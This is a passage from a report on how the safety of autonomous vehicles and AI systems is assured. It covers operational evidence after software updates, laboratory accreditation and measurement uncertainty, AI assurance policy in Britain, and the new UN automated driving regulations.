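The risk is about 1.5 times the approved level but still in the same broad risk category, so the change might be acceptable. If the operator then also delays emergency braking, the chance rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and above the limit. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift. Each relaxation seems harmless because no aircraft has left the runway. The drift shows up in the indicator only if the operator keeps counting failures by the original definition.

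But ten runs are too few for a reliable alarm. A back-up that still worked 75% of the time would fail more than twice in 47% of sets of ten runs. A threshold of 33 failures in 100 runs would give a false alarm only about 3% of the time and would almost certainly catch a drop to 50%, but the operator would have to wait ten times as long. Another weakness of the updated figure of 71% is that it combines 32 tests from before the change with ten runs after it. The ten runs alone give 60%.

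After a breach, the operator has to find the cause and respond before it leads to harm. According to Ratiu and colleagues, responses can range from lowering the speed to closing some areas or grounding the fleet. The developer may also need to retrain the software or revise the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of indicators to check the first. If a crash happens without any earlier breach lower in the argument, the developer has probably been measuring the wrong things.

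### When old miles count for new software

Changes in vehicle equipment or operating area, as well as software updates, can make past driving less predictive, as *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out. Discarding the old record after every change would waste good evidence. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much of that record should count, using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior that fits an assessor's stated beliefs.

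If an assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, a longer clean record for the old version can lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% on the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is bad. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, so this possibility gains weight.

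A stronger assumption, unconditional improvement, removes this effect. The assessor must have some confidence g, say 90%, that the new version is no worse than the old one, *whatever the old version's failure rate was*. If the old version has an extremely long clean record, the earlier conservative Bayesian formula gives the guaranteed confidence in the new one, with g replacing the assessor's prior confidence t and only the new version's clean trips counted. Suppose the engineers aimed for one failure in 10,000 trips and the developer wants to claim no more than one in 1,000. With t = 0.8 and no use of the old record, reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,730 clean trips. With an extremely long old record, it takes about 830 if g = 0.9 and none if g = 0.95.

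The old record can raise initial confidence only as far as g, so the assessor needs good grounds for that figure. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only trigger a safe action, the new system fails only where the old one would also have failed. This argument is strong for a reactor that can safely shut down at any time. It is weaker for a car, because needless braking can cause a crash. It hardly applies to a retrained neural network, which may improve in fog and get worse in low sun. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the stricter view that data from earlier versions probably cannot support any reliability claim for learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

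A developer could also estimate g from its own past updates. If none of 200 comparable updates had made the vehicle less safe, the usual calculation would put the share of harmful updates below 1.5% with 95% confidence. However, the developer would need to know that each of those updates was harmless, and fleets rarely drive far enough between releases to show this for severe crashes.

The same approach works when the conditions change but the software does not. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of encounters, down from 14%. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. They use the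 weaker assumption, so, by the 2022 paper's reasoning, a much longer winter record could eventually reduce the guaranteed confidence. They leave software updates to future work.

Operational evidence from before a change helps most just after the change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, found that this evidence can add substantially to confidence while there is still little experience with the new version. The size of the benefit depends on how strong the analysis of the change is.

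### How much to reassess

A regulator could require a full reassessment after every update, assess only the change, or approve a range of future changes in advance. Full reassessment needs the fewest assumptions, but it is slow, and vehicles may keep driving with a known fault while the developer waits months for approval. Full reassessment suits a new sensor system or a move to a very different city.

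Assessing only the change works if engineers can show what it affects. They can often do this for conventional software by tracing which parts use the altered code, but retraining a neural network can change its response to any image. Suppose the old network fails 100 of 10,000 test scenarios, and retraining fixes 60 of those failures but creates 30 new ones. An assessor who repeats only the 100 failed scenarios will see the 60 fixes but miss the 30 new failures. The total has fallen from 100 to 70, but the new failures might be more dangerous than the ones that were fixed. Assessors therefore need to repeat all the tests after retraining, even if the rest of the safety case remains valid.

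With approval in advance, assessors examine the procedure for making updates rather than each update. American law already allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve such plans for medical devices. For a driverless taxi, the plan might allow retraining on new images as long as the monitor and operating area stay the same. Each version would have to pass a fixed set of tests and run in 50 cars before it reached the rest, and the fleet would return to the previous version if an indicator was breached. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires developers to consider, for each software update, whether the indicators need to change. For example, an update that adds a manoeuvre may need a new indicator.

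Frequent updates give the acceptance test more chances to pass a harmful version. Suppose a developer releases 50 versions a year, five of them harmful, and the test passes a harmful version 5% of the time. The chance that at least one harmful version reaches the fleet within the year is then 23%. Small losses can also accumulate. If the rule allows each version's failure rate to be up to 2% higher than the previous version's, the failure rate can double after 35 releases without any of them breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every new version with the one the regulator originally approved.

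## What accreditation of a test laboratory establishes

A regulator that approves a taxi's updates in advance relies on the acceptance test, and therefore on the laboratory that runs it. To judge whether laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent and impartial, accreditors use a family of international standards, the ISO/IEC 17000 series. For a driverless shuttle, the work might divide as follows:

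| Standard | Who has to meet it | Example of their work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measuring how far away the shuttle detects a dummy pedestrian |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining one shuttle and judging whether it is fit for service |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Deciding whether the shuttle's design meets the requirements |
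| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditing how the maker runs its development |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Assessing all of the organisations above |

In the FCC's scheme for wireless speakers, the laboratory follows ISO/IEC 17025, the certification body follows ISO/IEC 17065, and the bodies that accredit them follow ISO/IEC 17011. ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories of any size. Inspectors need a separate standard because they rely more on professional judgement, while a laboratory mostly reports what a fixed method produced.

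Accreditors also evaluate one another against 17011, so that a buyer in Canada can accept a German laboratory's report without assessing the laboratory again. Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran the international arrangements for testing and inspection, and IAF ran those for certification. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) replaced both organisations on 1 January 2026 and runs a single recognition arrangement.

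Regulators can still refuse such results. The FCC's coming ban on Chinese laboratories, for example, will apply whatever their accreditation.

### Competence within a stated scope

An accredited laboratory has a scope, which lists the tests and sites for which assessors found it competent. If the scope lists only measuring detection distance in daylight at one track, the accreditation does not cover the same test at night or at another track, even if the same engineers use the same equipment.

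NVLAP, NIST's laboratory accreditation programme, has described its accreditation as "solely a finding of laboratory competence", with no guarantee of the test data. NIST (2016) required any accredited report that used the programme's name to state that clients must not use the report to claim product certification. It also allowed only the sites listed in a laboratory's scope of accreditation to use the name.

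Accreditation does not show that the test was the right one. A laboratory can accurately measure how far away a shuttle detects a dummy standing on an empty road, even though the real danger is a child running out from behind a parked van. Whoever chose the test, usually a regulator, a standards committee or the client, is responsible for that mismatch. The result also applies only to the vehicle the laboratory received, which the maker may have picked and tuned for the test.

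### What a laboratory has to show

A laboratory has to show that its method works, that it knows how large its errors could be, that its instruments agree with recognised standards and that its results agree with those of other laboratories.

Suppose the shuttle drives towards the dummy at 30 kilometres an hour, and the laboratory records the distance at which the software first reports a pedestrian. To validate the method, engineers could repeat the run with different operators, in different temperatures and with a fresh battery, and check that none of these changes the result by more than they can account for. They then estimate each source of uncertainty. These figures are invented:

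| Source | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Position of the shuttle | 0.10 m |
| Mismatch between the shuttle's clock and the track's | 0.60 m |
| Deciding which camera frame counts as the first detection | 0.45 m |
| All three combined | 0.76 m |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the laboratory adds their squares and takes the square root. Doubling the result gives an expanded uncertainty of 1.5 metres, and the true distance should be within that margin of the reading about 95% of the time. The breakdown also shows where to spend money. Halving the clock error, which is only seven hundredths of a second, would reduce the expanded uncertainty to 1.1 metres, while a perfect positioning system would hardly change it.

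Traceability means that an unbroken chain of calibrations connects the laboratory's instruments to national standards. The laboratory can trace its distance measurements to the metre, but it has no such standard for "detected a pedestrian". Someone has to define that, for example as three consecutive frames with a confidence score above 80%.

For comparisons, an organiser typically sends the same object to many laboratories and checks whether each result agrees with a reference value, given both uncertainties. The usual score is:

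E = (laboratory's value − reference value) / √(U² + U_ref²)

U and U_ref are the two expanded uncertainties, and a score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. If the reference value is 39.8 metres with an uncertainty of 0.4 metres, a laboratory that reports 41 metres with an uncertainty of 1.5 metres scores 0.77 and passes. If it had stated an uncertainty of 0.5 metres for the same reading, it would have scored 1.9 and failed. A laboratory can therefore make comparisons easier to pass by stating a large uncertainty, but its clients may then fail tests they would otherwise have passed.

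### Forty-one metres against a limit of forty

Suppose the rules require the shuttle to detect the dummy at 40 metres or more, and the laboratory reads 41 metres with its uncertainty of 1.5. Whether the shuttle passes depends on the decision rule, the agreed procedure for turning a reading into a verdict. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) describes several types, which would give these verdicts:

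| Decision rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Pass at 40 m or more, ignoring uncertainty | Pass |
| Pass at 40 m or more if the uncertainty is no more than 1 m, otherwise fail | Fail |
| Pass at 41.5 m or more, otherwise fail | Fail |
| Pass at 41.5 m or more, fail below 38.5 m, otherwise test again | Test again |

UKAS does not accept the rule in the top row, because a verdict that ignores uncertainty leaves the risk of error uncontrolled. The rules that use 41.5 metres have a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the reading needed to pass. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the shuttle, a reading exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of coming from a shuttle that falls short. A guard band as wide as the expanded uncertainty reduces that risk to at most 2.5% for any shuttle that passes. For the reading of 41 metres, the chance is about 9%.

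This protection puts the maker at a disadvantage. A shuttle with a true detection distance of 41 metres meets the requirement, but would pass with the guard band only about 25% of the time. At a laboratory with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, the guard band would end at 40.5 metres and the same shuttle would pass about 98% of the time. Makers therefore have a reason to use precise laboratories.

Many published test standards contain no decision rule, and UKAS notes that many do not mention uncertainty. The laboratory and its client must then agree on a rule. This is reasonable when the client is buying a measurement for its own use. For a vehicle on public roads, the people at risk have no part in that agreement, so the regulator should write the rule.

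None of these rules allows for a shuttle that behaves differently on each run. Suppose its detection distance averages 41 metres but typically varies by 3 metres between runs. Even with perfect instruments, it would detect the dummy too late on about 37% of runs. The requirement has to specify whether 40 metres applies to the average or to a stated share of runs, because better instruments cannot settle this.

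### Ninety-seven passes and ninety-one

Because the shuttle's behaviour varies, a laboratory may report how often the shuttle passes a test instead of reporting a distance. Suppose two laboratories each run the same shuttle through the same test 100 times. One reports 97 passes and the other 91.

Together they recorded 188 passes in 200 runs, or 94%. If both laboratories were measuring the same pass rate, the typical chance difference between their results would be:

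√(0.94 × 0.06 × 2/100) = 3.4 percentage points

The 6-point difference is about 1.8 standard errors, short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Two laboratories that ran the test identically would differ by at least six passes about one time in ten. One laboratory here may have used a dummy that is harder to see, but these results can't distinguish such an error from chance. If the true pass rates were 97% and 91%, each laboratory would need about 245 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

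The laboratories would still have to issue verdicts, and if the pass mark is 95, the shuttle would pass at one and fail at the other. If the shuttle's true pass rate were 94%, two laboratories that made no errors would reach opposite verdicts about half the time. A maker whose shuttle failed at one laboratory could try the other, and a regulator who saw only the successful report would not know about the failure.

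Using the same 100 scenarios at both laboratories could help, because the analyst can then compare results scenario by scenario. If the three scenarios that the shuttle failed at the first laboratory are among the nine it failed at the second, the laboratories disagree on six, all in the same direction. Chance would produce that only about 3% of the time, so the second laboratory's test is probably harsher. If the three and the nine do not overlap, the totals are still 97 and 91, but the laboratories disagree on twelve scenarios, nine in one direction and three in the other. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

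### What tests of autonomy lack

Laboratories that test single functions, such as automatic emergency braking, have standard dummies and agreed pass marks. Most tests of a whole driving task, or of an AI agent's behaviour, have no equivalent.

A comparison between laboratories needs a reference system that every laboratory can test and whose behaviour the organiser already knows. For driving, this could be a shuttle with frozen software into which engineers have put faults, such as braking late for one cyclist in ten. If a laboratory missed the faults, that would point to a weakness in its methods. The software must be frozen because a developer may update an online AI model between tests, whereas a steel block keeps its size as it travels between laboratories.

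Laboratories also need shared scenarios, and somebody has to keep some of them secret, because developers can train a system on tests they have seen. The scenarios need agreed pass marks, decision rules and definitions of terms. UKAS warns that "accuracy" in a specification can refer to the error in a reading, the resolution of the display or the uncertainty. In AI testing, it usually means the share of correct answers.

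A test that relies on human judgement, such as whether a taxi gave way politely, can still qualify for accreditation. UKAS gives the example of a test in which an examiner classifies smells. The laboratory must prepare the sample by a fixed method and keep it within measured limits of temperature and time, and the examiner must demonstrate 99.5% reliability in a daily test. An accreditor could ask the same of people who classify a taxi's behaviour from video, provided someone first built a set of clips with agreed answers.

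In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that pairs AI testers with organisations using generative AI, to help establish common practices. Pairing gives testers experience with real applications, but comparing laboratories requires several of them to test the same application.

Britain has given the underlying measurement problem to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. The new centre's aims include defining what AI tests measure, quantifying their uncertainty and making their results comparable, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, for an event on 10 November 2026. It makes sense to do this work before accrediting laboratories, because an accreditor cannot check a laboratory's uncertainty if nobody knows how to calculate it. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) lists the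 contract as worth £10.5 million before tax and running from April 2026 to March 2030.

### Britain's decision to wait

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered whether to accredit AI assurance firms in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). More than 524 companies in the country sold AI assurance and an estimated 12,500 people worked in the field, but the quality of their services was unclear. Some certifications for assurers existed, but UKAS had not accredited any of the organisations that issued them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

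The department compared three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. Accreditation would give good firms a recognised mark, make them easier to find in UKAS's public database and help them sell abroad. But the firms' services varied so much that common requirements would be hard to write, and there were too few standards to support accredited work. The department concluded that the market was not mature enough to get the full benefit of accreditation or process certification.

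It also objected that certifying a process can be slow and expensive. Common Criteria evaluations of security products take six months to a year on average. Certification also makes methods harder to change, and might give the impression that experts agree on how to test AI when they do not.

The department chose to start with the people who do assurance, and in June 2026 it launched a consortium to lay the foundations of an AI assurance profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, NPL and the standards body BSI among the members and puts the initial term at one year. The consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information assurers need from their clients. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes these as building blocks for a future professional certification scheme.

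The department's caution is justified for AI assurance as a whole, but less so for narrow tests. An accreditor could already assess a laboratory's ability to measure detection distance by a written method, and the scope of accreditation would show how little that covers. Missing standards are also a problem for certifying people, because an examiner can't test candidates on methods that the field has not agreed on. The roadmap also states that it is unclear which combination of skills assurers need.

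Accreditation has advanced where standards already existed. UKAS granted BSI its first accreditation for certifying AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001, as BMTA, a British testing association, reported on 27 January 2026. In February the American accreditor ANAB accredited the certifier DQS (2026) for the same work. The standard concerns how an organisation governs its AI, so a taxi company with clear responsibilities and well-kept risk records could meet it and still release software that brakes too late for cyclists.

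Standards bodies are also developing standards for assessors. BSI (2025) announced one for the bodies that audit AI management systems, intended to prevent a "wild west" of unchecked providers. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists draft guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, with comments open until 3 November. Until such schemes exist, accredited certificates will mostly cover the organisations that build AI rather than the AI systems.

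### BSI's three schemes

BSI, formerly the British Standards Institution, publishes standards and sells assessments against them. In October 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported three new AI schemes.

| Scheme | What BSI examines | Accreditation that BSI cites |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, quality management and supporting evidence, against the EU AI Act | For assessing biometric AI |
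| Performance of large language models | The outputs of a model that the client has adapted, against measurable criteria | For certifying management systems |
| Risk management for an AI product | How the client identifies and controls the product's risks | For certifying management systems |

Only the biometric scheme has an accreditation that matches the work. BSI obtained this temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditor in March (BSI, 2026). It covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical or behavioural attributes, or infer their emotions. BSI can therefore assess such products for the European market, where some high-risk systems need approval from an outside body.

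BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes a service closer to a laboratory test, in which BSI checks the model in realistic uses. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* applies two general frameworks, one from NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, to a single product. Both descriptions advertise BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, which concern its competence to audit organisations. A buyer could easily mistake these for accreditation to test models, but can check whether the accreditation's scope lists the particular test.

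Even the trade press confuses accreditation with certification. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* says that Corsight, a face recognition company, holds "ISO 42001 accreditation". Corsight holds a certificate, and accreditation applies to the body that issues it. BSI's separate review of Corsight's product is more informative about the technology, because BSI tested the product's performance on controlled datasets and degraded data and checked it for bias.

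### When the assessor works for the maker

An assessor can be competent and still have reasons to approve a bad product. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists consulting and training alongside certification, but BSI refuses to provide both consulting and certification to the same client where there may be a conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 17065 bars certifiers from designing or making the products they certify. The 2012 edition of the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, is more permissive. It allows inspectors to work for the company whose equipment they inspect, as long as the company keeps their responsibilities separate from design and production.

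The FAA used a similar in-house arrangement to certify the Boeing 737 MAX. It delegated much of the work to a unit of Boeing employees, who checked on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design met the rules. Boeing paid and managed these engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A US House committee published these figures in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes.

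The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the regulator. The engineers had the skill to see why the result mattered, so an accreditor who assessed only their competence would have found little to criticise.

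The case for delegation is stronger than the crashes suggest. A manufacturer's employees know its design best. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Delegation was also routine during the nine years from February 2009 in which no passenger died in an accident on an American airline. An outside laboratory would have been free of pressure from Boeing's managers, but it might never have learned of the simulator session. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, British AI assurers have the same difficulty because clients are often unwilling to share the information an assessment requires.

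Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act for it, and a company that interferes with their work can face penalties. A regulator could also check a random sample of their approvals. If it found no mistakes in 60, it could claim with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% were wrong. That would be useful evidence about the unit as a whole, but the sample would probably miss a single dangerous approval among thousands. The regulator therefore has to review the most hazardous functions itself, but it relies partly on the maker's analysis to identify them, and Boeing's analysis underrated the hazard of MCAS.

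## Certification of vehicles and machinery by third parties

An airliner needs a regulator's approval before any airline can fly it. New cars need approval in some countries but not in others. In Europe and Japan, a public authority examines the design and grants type approval, which covers every vehicle built to that design. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls.

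On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving, one for each approach, with the same technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they apply to systems that can perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain. They therefore cover both driverless taxis and motorway systems that let the driver look away until the system hands back control.

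| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty behind it | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who decides before sale | A type-approval authority | Depends on national law; in the United States, the maker |
| Effect in other countries | Countries applying the regulation accept the approval | None |
| Position in December 2026 | Countries can still object | Countries decide how to adopt it |

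Regulation No. 185 can take effect around 30 January 2027 at the earliest, and no authority can grant an approval under it before then. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date for the rules, about a month after the vote.

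The Global Technical Regulation does not directly bind manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 Agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA is consulting until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety management and safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that summarises UN vehicle rules, reports that China has based a more detailed national regulation on the draft.

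### An application from start to finish

A company that wants to sell a driverless shuttle for city streets applies to a type-approval authority, such as Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. The authority can give the audits and tests to a technical service, an organisation it has designated for such work. The technical service is often a private company, such as the German testing group TÜV SÜD.

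| Stage | The maker | The authority or its technical service |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Shows how it finds and controls risks over the vehicle's whole life | Audits the policy, responsibilities and records |
| Safety case | Writes the argument and supplies the evidence | Looks for gaps and unsupported claims |
| Tests | Runs simulations, track tests and road tests | Runs its own tests to check the maker's account |
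| Decision | Answers questions and corrects faults | The authority alone grants or refuses approval |
| Service | Monitors the fleet and reports problems | Reviews the reports and can act on the approval |

Under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the auditor checks that the maker's safety policy covers its objectives, the risks of automated driving, who is responsible for what, and how the company engages staff in a culture of safety. One suggested edit, meant to shorten the text, would refer to the existence of communication channels instead of "effective communication channels". This would also make the audit easier to pass, because a company can have a hotline for reporting faults that its staff are afraid to use. Boeing's engineers, for example, had formal ways to raise concerns.

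The maker does most of the testing, and has to show that its simulator and other test tools are credible. The authority runs confirmatory tests, which check the maker's results rather than measure safety from scratch. Suppose the maker reports that the shuttle copes with a certain cut-in 99.9% of the time, and the technical service repeats the manoeuvre 60 times. If the true figure is 95%, the chance that at least one run will fail is also 95%. If the true figure is 99%, that chance is only 45%, although the shuttle fails ten times as often as the maker reported. Confirmatory tests can therefore expose only gross exaggeration.

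An approval covers every shuttle built to the approved design. Permission to run a bus service is separate and depends on national and local law. If the maker changes the design, it must tell the authority, which decides whether the approval still holds.

Once the shuttles are in service, they must record safety-relevant data, and the maker must monitor and report how they perform. The draft guidance includes report templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Choosing those thresholds is difficult. In October the European Commission presented research on two warning signs, the distance to the vehicle in front and the time to collision, using recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes. Distance scored 0.883 and time scored 0.832 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A score of 0.883 means that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as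 more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. An indicator that good might catch 80% of crashes but also flag 20% of normal driving. It could help an authority compare a fleet's driving from month to month, but it would produce far too many alarms to investigate one by one.

Assessors need unusually broad knowledge. The 1958 Agreement requires technical services to have relevant skills and experience, and authorities can check these against accreditation standards. An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires assessors who know the car industry's standards for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and for hazards that arise without a malfunction (ISO 21448), and can relate them to cybersecurity. That is a sensible minimum, but an expert in both standards may still be unable to tell whether a traffic simulation is realistic. GlobalAutoRegs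 reports that the qualifications authorities and technical services need were among the unsettled issues at a UN workshop on using virtual tests more widely.

Regulation No. 185 has a paragraph on the competence of authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether this paragraph also applied to countries that accept another country's approval, and Britain replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore have to admit a vehicle without employing anyone who could judge its safety case.

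### A competent and careful driver

According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary, the central requirement is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk for the vehicle's occupants or other road users. This is stricter than being safer than the average driver, but the requirement has no numerical threshold.

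Regulation No. 157 contains one attempt to turn such a driver into figures. When another car cuts in on a motorway, its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared. These figures can also illustrate a different case, in which a child steps out from behind a parked van:

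| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 16 m | 17 m | 33 m |
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 7 m | 17 m |

If the child appears 20 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h, the model driver could not have stopped in time either, so the shuttle would pass a comparison that starts when the child appears. But a careful driver who saw a row of vans outside a school might have slowed to 30 km/h and stopped with 3 metres to spare. The model captures much of a driver's competence but leaves out much of the care a driver takes before there is anything to react to.

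The result also depends on the model's reaction time. If the child appears 35 metres ahead, a driver travelling at 50 km/h who starts braking after 1.15 seconds stops just in time. One who takes 1.5 seconds needs 38 metres and hits the child. An authority would therefore treat the collision as unavoidable if its standard for competence was the slower driver, but as a failure if it required the faster driver's reaction time.

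GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that lets manufacturers choose how to show that a system meets the standard. They may compare the system with a reference driver, define the behaviour expected of a careful driver, or combine the two, and no approach is presumed better. They must explain their choice and allow for national differences. This flexibility is useful because a reference driver suits emergency braking, while rules of behaviour suit speed near a school. However, it also means that two manufacturers can both claim to meet the standard after showing quite different things.

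"Unreasonable risk" also has several meanings. ISO 26262 defines it as risk that society finds morally unacceptable in a given context. The EU's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles define it as an overall risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Suppose a shuttle halves the injury rate of careful drivers but often fails to detect wheelchair users. It could pass the EU's test, but most people would call the risk to wheelchair users unreasonable if a better training set could remove it. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such rules more concrete, either by giving makers metrics and checklists or by defining "safety" and "risk" more precisely. The wheelchair example suggests that the definitions have to come first, since even a precise metric for average risk would not reveal the problem.

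### Judgement in place of pass marks

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the two regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, also says they set no single, clear-cut performance metric.

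Fixed tests work well for a seat belt, because engineers know roughly what forces a crash will put on it. A driving system meets far more situations than any authority could test, and a maker who knows the official tests can train the system to pass them. A pass mark set for a motorway lorry would also make little sense for a campus shuttle. If the pass mark were a maximum death rate, no one could check it before sale, because the test would take too many miles of driving. In its rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission similarly considered the systems so complex that makers' documentation had to supplement the performance requirements and tests.

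Two authorities may reach different verdicts on the same evidence. This matters more for type approval than for purely national rules, because one approval lets a maker sell in many countries. Suppose ten authorities each have a 5% chance of accepting a particular inadequate safety case, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one would accept it is 40%, and the maker needs only one. UN regulations normally require authorities to tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for a maker to try them in turn, but the maker can still go first to the authority with the most lenient reputation. A country that finds vehicles breaching the rules can stop their sale until the fault is fixed, but only after they have reached its market.

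Some of the disagreement may come from the text of Regulation No. 185. In September, Britain pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. The European Commission then proposed more uniform audits of safety management and recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan would have been useful when robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan.

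The UN's main remedy is a guidance document, which a working party submitted in November. One of the document's aims is to make practice more uniform among makers, authorities and inspection bodies (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It creates no new obligations, so an authority could still depart from it. It may also come late, as it could be adopted in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 could take effect (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Some countries had wanted to finish it sooner, but others worried that this would disrupt their national consultations.

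European experience suggests that authorities will need such help for years. The European Commission (2025) started work on an interpretation of its own rules in 2022, published it in 2024 and followed it with two addenda, the second on testing and the operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended the rules in March, adding specifications for automated valet parking.

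The drafters were right not to wait for a pass mark that nobody knows how to set. But they could measure how much authorities disagree, as laboratories do when they test the same object and compare results. Five authorities could review the same anonymised safety case, containing a few deliberate flaws, and publish their verdicts. If three of them missed a flaw, that would be a better reason to revise the guidance than complaints from manufacturers. The new UN workshops on applying the rules, which first met on 15 October, would be a good place to organise this.

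Some systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from perception to decisions, and Japan has asked for a review of whether these systems need their own requirements. Such a model's decisions are hard to explain or reproduce, and the cause of a crash is hard to find. A safety case with separate arguments for detection, reaction and braking does not fit a model without separate parts.

Britain has also suggested letting authorities approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier selling the same software to five manufacturers would then avoid repeating much of the assessment. Separate approval is difficult because braking distance depends on the vehicle as well as the software, and because the supplier and the manufacturer may each hold information the other needs. Britain also notes in its paper that legal responsibility could become unclear.

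The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, which would regulate how makers handle data, training and changes. One stated advantage is that updated models would not need new approval. This would speed up fixes, but without a fixed set of tests for every release, a worse version could be released even under a well-run process.

### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

A tractor that tows trailers around a port need not use public roads, so EU law can treat it as machinery. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Makers of most machines declare conformity themselves, but makers of a short list of products must use a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before sale. Unlike a vehicle's technical service, the notified body issues the certificate itself.

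Two entries on that list concern machine learning. One covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The other covers machines with such systems built in, unless the systems have already been put on the market separately. For these machines, the notified body has to assess only the learned system.

All three parts of the description have to apply:

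| System on a yard tractor | Uses machine learning | Performs a safety function | Changes in use | Within the two entries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule that brakes for obstacles | No | Yes | No | No |
| Network that keeps learning shorter routes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Network that detects people and keeps learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network that detects people, frozen before sale | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear, probably not |

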